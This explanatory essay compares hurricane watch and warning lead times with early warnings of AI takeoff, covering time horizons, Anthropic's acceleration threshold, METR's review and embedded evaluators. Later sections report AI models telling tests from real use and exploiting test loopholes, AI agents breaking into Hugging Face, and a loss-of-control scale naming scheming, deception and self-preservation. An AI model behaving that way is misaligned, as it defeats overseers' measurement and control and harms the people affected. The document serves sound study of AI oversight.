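The National Hurricane Center (NHC) first used the new policy on June 18, 2017, for a disturbance approaching Trinidad that became Tropical Storm Bret. The next day it issued *Potential Tropical Cyclone Three Advisory Number 1* (2017) for a disturbance in the Gulf of Mexico with 40 mph winds and an 80 percent chance of becoming a tropical cyclone within two days. NHC immediately issued a tropical storm warning for much of the Louisiana coast.

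The disturbance was about 305 miles south of the mouth of the Mississippi and moving at 9 mph. Its tropical-storm-force winds reached up to 205 miles from its centre, so the nearest of them could have been only about 11 hours from the coast. It became Tropical Storm Cindy the following day. Under the old policy, Louisiana would have had no tropical storm warning until then, and strong winds might already have arrived.

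In August, NHC started advisories on a disturbance east of the Caribbean islands that later became Hurricane Harvey. Beven (2017), in *Potential Tropical Cyclone Nine Discussion Number 1*, explains that the disturbance's circulation was becoming better defined and that it could become a tropical storm before reaching the islands. Its winds were only 35 mph, so unlike Cindy it had to strengthen before it could bring tropical storm conditions. An aircraft due that afternoon would probably find that a tropical cyclone had formed. NHC named the storm Harvey later that day, so the new policy added only a few hours of lead time.

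Beven's forecast also shows how hard it is to predict the strength of such a system. Some models predicted slow strengthening, while two major global models predicted that the storm would fall apart over the Caribbean. Beven forecast a hurricane with 75 mph winds within four days, which was still at the low end of the forecasts from models designed to predict intensity. Harvey did fall apart over the Caribbean, but it re-formed in the Gulf of Mexico and struck Texas as a major hurricane eight days after that first forecast.

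Ten days after the first advisory on Harvey, the National Hurricane Center issued a tropical storm watch for parts of North and South Carolina. Its *Potential Tropical Cyclone Ten Advisory Number 1* (2017) put the chance of formation at 70 percent and predicted a tropical storm by the next day, but the disturbance never became one. The next name on the list, Irma, went to a different storm that formed in the eastern Atlantic three days later.

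Three of these four disturbances became named storms. That is about what we would expect from formation chances of 70 to 80 percent, though four cases are too few to establish a success rate.

### How much notice the change has gained

NHC's annual verification reports don't count potential tropical cyclones or show what share of them developed. The best available measure of the benefit is NOAA's report to the Inspector General of an average of 18 to 21 hours of extra notice. With that much more, Texas would have had about 30 hours' notice of Bill's first strong winds, close to the standard 36.

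This average comes from the agency that issues the alerts. The gain varies widely between storms and was only a few hours for Harvey. When a storm forms well away from land, NHC has time to issue ordinary alerts, so the change matters most for storms that form within about a day and a half of the coast.

NHC has also become more willing to predict a dangerous hurricane before a storm forms. In 2024 it forecast that the disturbance that became Helene would be a major hurricane within 72 hours. This was its first such forecast for a system that was not yet a tropical cyclone, according to the *NHC Verification Report Preview*, which credits better regional hurricane models and forecasters' greater trust in them.

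That forecast would have been hard to imagine when Humberto formed in 2007. NHC's intensity forecasts for Atlantic storms that strengthen rapidly are still too low on average, but Cangialosi and Martinez report that the average shortfall shrank from 26 knots in 2010 to 2014 to 16 knots in 2020 to 2024.

### Forecasts before a watch is due

Under the 2017 policy, NHC could begin advisories on a disturbance only when it required a watch or warning on land. Until then, people who needed more than 48 hours to prepare had no official track forecast or cone unless the storm had already formed.

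*NWS is Changing the Issuance Criteria for Tropical Cyclone Advisory Products* (Schoor, 2025) announced that, beginning in May 2025, NHC could start issuing advisories before a storm forms, up to 72 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds or storm surge to reach land. NHC no longer has to issue a watch or warning at the same time. The lead times for watches and warnings stay the same.

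Port Ansel, the imaginary Florida town, shows the difference. Strong winds will again arrive at 11 a.m. on Friday, but this time the storm forms only at 3 p.m. on Thursday. If forecasters see the danger in time, these are the earliest regular advisories at which NHC could act:

| Policy | First full forecast | Watch | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2017 | Thursday, 5 p.m. | None before the warning | Thursday, 5 p.m. |
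| 2017 to 2024 | Wednesday, 11 a.m. | Wednesday, 11 a.m. | Wednesday, 11 p.m. |
| Since 2025 | Tuesday, 11 a.m. | Wednesday, 11 a.m. | Wednesday, 11 p.m. |

The town needs 18 hours to evacuate. Under the oldest policy, the warning would come with exactly 18 hours left, so the county would have to order an evacuation immediately. Since 2017, the county could get 36 hours' warning, which would leave time to open shelters and wait for daylight.

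The extra day of lead time since 2025 matters more for a city that needs 60 hours to evacuate. Its officials would get a cone and wind speed probabilities 12 hours before they had to decide, rather than 12 hours too late as under the 2017 policy. The emergency managers who told the Inspector General's auditors that watches came too late were already relying on products like these.

Separating the forecast from the alert also lets NHC share what it knows without telling people to prepare. A three-day forecast for a disturbance can help a hospital or a county planner even if it is too uncertain to justify a watch for several hundred miles of coast.

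Cangialosi and colleagues mention the 72-hour limit when describing which systems receive forecasts, but they don't show how often NHC used the extra day in 2025. The National Weather Service's *Potential Tropical Cyclone* page still gives the old 48-hour limit.

Formation still affects how early people get a forecast. Once a storm has formed, NHC publishes a five-day track even if the storm is far from land. For a disturbance, the full forecast can begin at most three days before strong winds or surge are expected.

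### Forecasting a storm without a centre

Forecasts for potential tropical cyclones are probably less accurate than those for storms that have formed. A track forecast predicts the path of the storm's centre, and a broad disturbance may not have one yet. If the centre forms 60 miles east of where forecasters expected, the forecast starts with a 60-mile error even if they predicted the storm's movement perfectly.

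Forecasters had this difficulty with Bill. In their first discussion of the storm, archived by the National Hurricane Center (NHC), they described its motion as relatively uncertain because the centre had only just formed, and advised people not to focus on the exact track. The forecasts turned out well, with average track errors of 16 to 26 nautical miles at 24 to 48 hours ahead. These were far below the usual errors for those years, though the NHC made only a handful of forecasts for Bill.

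NHC's official accuracy statistics don't measure forecasts made before a storm forms. They include a forecast only if the system was a tropical cyclone both when NHC made the forecast and at the time being forecast. But Cangialosi and colleagues found that Atlantic track errors were larger for weaker storms at every forecast range, which suggests that they are even larger for disturbances.

If so, the cone may be too narrow for a potential tropical cyclone, because NHC sets its width from past official errors. Warnings may also have to cover more coast. In the earlier example of a storm with hurricane-force winds across 60 nautical miles of coast, a 36-hour track error of 46 nautical miles required a warning for 152 nautical miles. If the error were 50 percent larger for a disturbance, the warning would have to cover 198 nautical miles.

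### Alerts for storms that never form

Brown warned in 2017 that false alarms could make watches and warnings less effective over time and damage trust in NHC's forecasts. The evidence for this is mixed, but alerts are likely to look more baseless when no storm forms, as happened with Potential Tropical Cyclone Ten.

Warning before a storm forms adds fewer false alarms than it may seem, because most places under a warning escape the worst winds anyway. Suppose a town in a warned area has a 25 percent chance of dangerous winds once a storm exists. If the storm has only an 80 percent chance of forming, and the disturbance is harmless otherwise, the town's chance falls to 20 percent and the share of false alarms rises from 75 to 80 percent. Cangialosi and Martinez note that even after Helene had formed, tropical storm and hurricane warnings covered parts of the Florida Panhandle, Alabama and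 western Georgia that did not get those winds.

A disturbance can also bring dangerous winds without becoming a tropical cyclone. In that case the alert is correct even if the formation forecast was wrong.

A household that should evacuate when the risk reaches 10 percent should do so whether the risk is 20 or 25 percent. If it waits for the storm to form, it might no longer have time to leave.

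## What an alert about AI takeoff could be based on, and how early it would have to come

An alert about AI takeoff would have to reach companies and governments while they could still respond, and probably before anyone could confirm that takeoff had begun. Researchers already measure things that could trigger an alert, such as how long a task an AI model can complete and how fast models improve, but these measurements have large errors. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, based on the models it expected to have rather than those it had tested.

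### The feedback loop

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. A better model does more of this work, so the next one arrives sooner and does even more. Rodriguez calls this recursive self-improvement (RSI) in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Others use that term only for a system that designs its successor with no human help.

The loop can run for years before it changes much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the research effort of AI systems could grow about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold and each unit of it does ten times as much work. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. Suppose that human effort stays at 100 units and AI effort grows 25-fold every year:

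| | AI effort | Total effort | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before AI matches humans | 0.16 | 100.16 | |
| One year before | 4 | 104 | 4% |
| AI matches humans | 100 | 200 | 92% |
| One year after | 2,500 | 2,600 | 1,200% |

Someone who watched only the total would see almost nothing until the last year before AI matched humans.

Progress would not rise as steeply as effort, since experiments take time and computing power, and the easiest ideas run out. The loop sustains itself only if AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose a model's capability doubles in four months. If each further doubling takes 80 percent as long as the last, five doublings take about 13 months. They take 20 months at a steady pace, and about 33 months if each takes 25 percent longer than the last. But the first two doublings take 7.2, 8 and 9 months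 in the three cases, so it would be hard to distinguish the cases from early measurements.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, looked for such limits in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress at Anthropic in the following 12 months, but it wasn't confident of this because its view of the limits had changed several times as it learned more.

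### The deadline

NHC measures lead time to the arrival of the first strong winds, because preparing is no longer safe after that. The equivalent for AI takeoff is the last moment when companies and governments can still carry out a response, which differs between responses.

Securing a model means protecting its weights, the numbers produced in training that anyone would need to run a copy. The security has to be in place before the first serious attempt at theft, since improving it afterwards won't bring the weights back. Rodriguez reports that by the time Anthropic reaches its threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

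One company can pause training quickly, but the pause does little if its competitors carry on. International rules would solve that problem, but they would take the longest because they depend on negotiators, legislatures and inspectors, who don't work faster when AI development speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the events of the last century happen in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and far riskier course.

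### Working back from the danger level

The calculation below is an illustration, as nobody knows at what level AI becomes dangerous or whether one number could express it. If a response takes R months and the measured capability doubles every D months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(R/D) in the meantime. The trigger for the alert must therefore be

trigger = danger level / 2^(R/D)

If a response takes six months and capability doubles every four months, capability grows 2.8-fold during the response, so the alert must trigger at about 35 percent of the danger level. If true capability could be twice the measured capability, the alert must trigger at a measured level of about 18 percent.

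| Time the response takes | Growth meanwhile | Trigger, as a share of the danger level | Trigger with a possible twofold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 84% | 42% |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 59% | 30% |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 35% | 18% |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 12.5% | 6% |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 1.6% | 0.8% |

A twofold error shortens the notice by one doubling time, or four months. A response that takes two years would need an alert at less than 2 percent of the danger level, when few people would take it seriously. Negotiators would have to start before any alert, or do enough work in advance to shorten the response that remains. Shortening a response from six months to three would allow the alert to come at 59 percent of the danger level instead of 35 percent.

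These figures are based on the old trend, so they would be too high during a takeoff, and the alert would come too late in the one case people need it for. If the doubling time fell to two months, a six-month response would need a trigger of 12.5 percent, or 6 percent allowing for the error.

Measuring also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, and can take much longer to publish. The public also can't test models that companies keep private. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If two months pass between the end of training and a published result, a response that takes six months needs eight months of lead time, and the trigger drops to 25 percent, or 12.5 percent after allowing for the error.

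A low trigger causes more false alarms. By the cost-loss rule, these are worth accepting when the response is a small burden, such as better security, but this is less clear when the response is a long pause.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon comes closest to the "measured capability" in the calculation. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works.

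*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It has since been doubling faster, about every four months.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the model's time horizon. The top of that range is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings, which is about 11 months of progress if time horizons double every four months. Anyone using this estimate to time a six-month response could have been off by more than six months. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it then had.

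Suppose the danger level is a horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks. If the response takes six months, the alert would have to come at 57 hours, or at 28 hours to allow for a twofold error. Since 57 hours is just above METR's interval and 28 hours is well inside it, in May an alert might already have been due, or might have been many months away.

It is reasonable to allow for a twofold error in the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that shift is equivalent to nearly five months of progress. The trend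 is therefore more reliable than the horizon measured for a given model, but a trigger depends on both.

The same multiple of human time can also be a bigger step for a model at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, equal multiples of human time add roughly equal difficulty, so percentages of a danger level are more meaningful for tasks that take hours.

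In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research takes similar judgment, so a time horizon based on tasks that a computer can mark may rise long before AI can run the whole research loop.

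### What the companies measure in their own research

OpenAI measures how often its agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, finish real research work on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives these success rates for 2026:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates varied with the kind of work. In October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as the models improved, in which case the figures understate the gain.

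A success rate of 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50 percent horizon of about three hours or less. The lower end of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, an older model from another company, is almost three times as long. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals about six months of progress, so it matters a great deal whether a trigger refers to test tasks or to real work.

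Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have relied too much on tests. Naam finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual work from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. These results are a good reason to expect false alarms from alerts based on test scores. They are a weaker reason to expect no takeoff, because AI can speed up research a lot while people still choose the projects and check the results.

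Anthropic publishes the share of its AI research that its Claude models lead under human supervision. It put this share at under 1 percent in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their judgment would affect these figures. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd extended the trend and found that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But a trend over so short a period can't show whether the last, hardest parts of research will take much longer to automate.

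Staff opinions are a poor basis for an alert. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. For example, someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait three days for an experiment to finish.

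### Whether progress has doubled

The most direct test for takeoff is whether progress has sped up. From August 12 to October 29, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

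So a year of data was enough to show that progress had accelerated, but not whether it had doubled. The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives speedup factors from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. OpenAI's data show a smaller change, of about 17 percent. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, against the 14 that Epoch measured for the whole field from late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). However, the two periods overlap, and the two versions of the index may differ.

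Faster progress also doesn't prove that the loop is responsible. METR was confident that Anthropic had not just increased its computing power faster than before, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast. With errors this large, nobody can tell whether the true figure is above or below two.

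Outsiders can't check most of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a problem for any public alert about takeoff, because publishing evidence of the danger may help bring it about.

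### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR calls it an early-warning threshold, meant to come before the danger. Any margin it leaves shrinks quickly, because as much progress happens during a six-month response as used to happen in a year.

The threshold, which is based on the pace of research, replaced a simpler one based on full automation. In a May review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's case in its February 2026 risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The newer threshold can catch an acceleration of the kind METR later found, which the simpler one would have missed, but it requires someone to measure the pace of research.

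Over the following months Anthropic moved from denying that it had met the threshold to announcing that it had:

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report puts the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| November 5 | METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast |
| November 9 | Anthropic says its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, but is uncertain |
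| November 10 | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The private version of the August report expressed less certainty than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Telling the public "less than two" was accurate, but it left out the most useful information, that Anthropic could not rule out having crossed its own threshold.

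METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If they had, Anthropic's announcement came almost four months late, and time horizons can double in that time.

Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the two statements in November are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The second resembles a warning for a storm that has not yet formed. It appeared in an amendment to the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, a document few people read for safety advice.

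### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels for AI that improves itself. A model reached the lower level, "High", if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The upper level, "Critical", required fully automated research. One sign of this would be a superhuman AI researcher. Another would be a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

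An alert based on that second sign would come very late. If OpenAI waited three months to be sure that progress was five times as fast, its models would meanwhile advance as much as they used to in 15 months. The lower level could come early enough for preparation, but "like an assistant" is hard to measure, and assessors could easily disagree by months about when it was reached.

Google DeepMind's approach in 2025 included an explicit margin. It set an alert threshold below each critical capability level, to flag that a model might reach the critical level before the company tested again. The formula for the trigger also gives the size of such a margin. If capability doubles every four months and the company tests every three, the alert threshold should be no higher than 59 percent of the critical level, before any allowance for error or response time. Allowing for a six-month response as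 well lowers that limit to 21 percent.

### Alerts from outside the companies

A company that issues an alert about its own models may worry its investors or have to delay a product. Several proposals would have someone else issue the alerts, or at least receive the data.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators that people may be losing control of an AI system: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in behaviour. The warning levels run from 0 to 5:

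| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has failed, corrections don't work and harm is large |

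The Institute says that all seven indicators have already appeared in tests, research and real use, which by its own definitions would put the world at level 2 or higher. The lower levels could support a watch. Level 5, like an extreme wind warning, would confirm a disaster that people could no longer avoid. The scale also doesn't measure takeoff itself, since models that sped up research enormously while obeying every instruction would not raise the level.

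In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposes instead that a council of AI companies and intelligence officials meet every week to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities. It would send a classified assessment to one senior White House official, who could order more tests or convene an emergency response. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow only about 4 percent between meetings. The council could also see the evidence that companies remove from public reports. But the public would get no alert, and the plan depends on companies knowing what their systems are doing. In July, OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

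OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, it has also published how the perplexity of its models has improved, and proposed this as a way to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text in the first stage of training. Companies can measure it before a model is finished, so it would give earlier notice than tests of released models. However, a small improvement in prediction can change what a model can do a lot or hardly at all.

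### Sorting the signals into "possible" and "expected"

The hurricane terms suggest issuing a watch when takeoff is possible and a warning when it is expected. Takeoff is possible when the upper end of the plausible range reaches the trigger, and expected when the central estimate does. If the trigger is progress at twice the old pace, Anthropic's private report justified a watch in August, and METR's estimate of about twice the old pace barely supported a warning in November.

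| Signal | Value in 2026 | Alert it could support | Would it come before takeoff is confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 8.5 to 55 hours for Claude Mythos Preview | Possible | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 35% success in October | Possible | Yes |
| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | 26% in August | Possible | Yes |
| Anthropic's expectations of future models | Threshold met, November 10 | Expected | Yes |
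| Pace of progress at Anthropic | 1.9 times the old pace, interval 1.5 to 2.8 | Expected | Partly, as progress is already faster |
| The Institute for Security and Technology's level 5 | Not reached | None in time | No |

The first three signals can rise while overall progress stays on trend, so they give the most notice and the most false alarms. The pace of progress is better evidence, but by the time it has doubled, the loop may already be running. The speed-up at Anthropic was larger than some forecasters had expected. Thezvi, who was not surprised, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The forecast *AI 2027* predicted that such a speed-up would happen, but several months later than it did.

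A watch could therefore be based on the early signals and call for steps that would do little harm if takeoff didn't come, such as securing weights, giving outside evaluators access and drafting the terms of a pause. A warning would require faster progress, evidence that AI was causing it, and a forecast that it would continue. Companies could then pause within weeks if they had already agreed on the terms. If an agreement between states takes two years to negotiate, talks would have to begin before either alert.

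## How far the hurricane comparison holds for AI

The main lesson from hurricanes, to act on a plan made beforehand even when the probability is low, also applies to AI takeoff. The numbers don't apply, because the National Hurricane Center (NHC) sizes its warnings using years of forecasts checked against actual storms, and nobody has observed an AI takeoff from start to finish. Companies and governments can also change the danger itself by how they react to an alert, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

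### No past takeoffs to learn from

NHC's wind model can simulate a thousand versions of a storm because forecasters have a record of their errors on earlier storms. AI forecasters have no such record. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) considers whether a computer's victory at the board game Go meant that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, was ten years away. He writes that we would need statistics from a thousand Earths where the same thing had happened to find out.

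Asking experts for a date doesn't give a reliable forecast, because their answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 AI researchers in which one group gave a 50 percent chance that within 121 years machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Another group, asked about every task, gave the same chance within 44 years, which is 77 years sooner, though the two questions mean almost the same thing. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay points out that the first group had already estimated dates for a series of individual occupations, and may have pushed the final answer back to stay consistent.

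Smaller milestones work better, because forecasters can check them within a year or two. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. Only two answered. One named a score of 80 to 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a computer can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best systems at the time scored 50 to 60 percent, and within months one system reached about 70 percent.

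With enough forecasts like that, forecasters could calculate their typical error, the kind of figure NHC uses to set its margins. Suppose they predict milestones a year ahead and are off by five months on average. A government that needs six months to respond to takeoff should start when forecasters predict takeoff is 11 months away. If the errors follow a bell curve, takeoff would still come before the government was ready about one time in five.

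Checking whether probabilities are accurate takes many forecasts. If events that forecasters call 10 percent likely actually happen 20 percent of the time, a set of 20 forecasts will still look accurate (two events or fewer) about one time in five. With 100 forecasts, the chance of missing the error drops below 1 percent. But AI forecasts tend to be wrong together, because one burst of progress makes every milestone early, so 100 of them may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent forecasts.

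We may also learn little about a takeoff from forecast errors in ordinary years. The acceleration at Anthropic surprised METR and several other forecasters, but Anthropic's own estimate was closer. About six weeks before METR published, thezvi notes, the company had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for a new model.

NHC has a similar problem with storms that strengthen rapidly, and it scores those forecasts separately. AI forecasters could do the same for periods when progress speeds up, although they have only one such period so far. They can copy NHC's practice of scoring forecasts and adding a margin, but they have no reason to copy its customary threshold of about 10 percent.

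### An alert can change the danger

A warning doesn't change a hurricane's path, but an alert about AI takeoff could change the course of the takeoff, which depends partly on the people who would hear the alert. They might slow down together, or each might speed up for fear of falling behind. The Indian Express reported that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

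NHC warnings can't strengthen a storm, so NHC never has to calculate whether a warning would do more harm than good in the way an alert about AI takeoff could. Suppose the chance of serious harm is 20 percent without an alert, and that an alert would either produce a slowdown, which cuts the chance to 10 percent, or set off a race, which raises it to 30 percent. The alert lowers the risk only if a slowdown is more likely than a race. If serious harm counts as a loss of 100 and the disruption from the alert itself as a loss of 2, a slowdown has to be at least 60 percent likely before the alert is worth issuing.

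Evacuations are a closer match for AI. The evacuation before Hurricane Rita created a second danger on the roads, which Texas could have reduced by planning ahead. For AI, planning ahead would mean agreeing in advance on the terms of a pause, so that each company knows its competitors will stop too. The case for planning the response first is therefore stronger for AI than for hurricanes.

An alert that led people to prevent the event would also look like a false alarm. If eight of ten alerts would have come true without a response, and the response prevents five of those eight, the record will show three hits and seven false alarms, although only two alerts were baseless. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by stating what they expect if companies carry on as before, and by scoring the early signs as well as the outcome.

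AI models can react to being measured, whereas a storm doesn't weaken when an aircraft flies into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models that increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. An alert based on test scores therefore needs a wider margin than statistical error alone would require, and evaluators need to see how models behave in everyday work.

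### Companies that measure themselves

NHC has no financial interest in a storm's strength, and government aircraft collect much of its data. An AI company has a stake in what it reports. It can gain by playing down danger or by overstating its progress to impress investors. Outsiders have usually tested only finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses an unreleased model internally. An acceleration in research would also show up first in internal use.

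In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Six companies, including both of theirs, then signed a White House accord that committed them to independent outside evaluation. All of this is voluntary. By the end of November the main arrangements were these:

| Company | Evaluator | What the evaluator gets | Main limit |
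|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Company laptops, office space and internal tools for six people | Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information from reports |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Narrow reviews of biological risk | Needs permission to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Selected models and records for six people over four months | OpenAI must approve the employees they speak to |
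| OpenAI | METR | Data from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | A handful of models for six weeks | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has gone further, giving METR access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams and letting it publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's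 three levels of access.

Accenture, the consulting company, is a more doubtful choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need and rules out owning shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

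OpenAI named its four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can report their findings about it only to OpenAI and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. They take no payment and can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

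The Apollo team will examine whether training encourages models to work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes another condition, that the team can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work.

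In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

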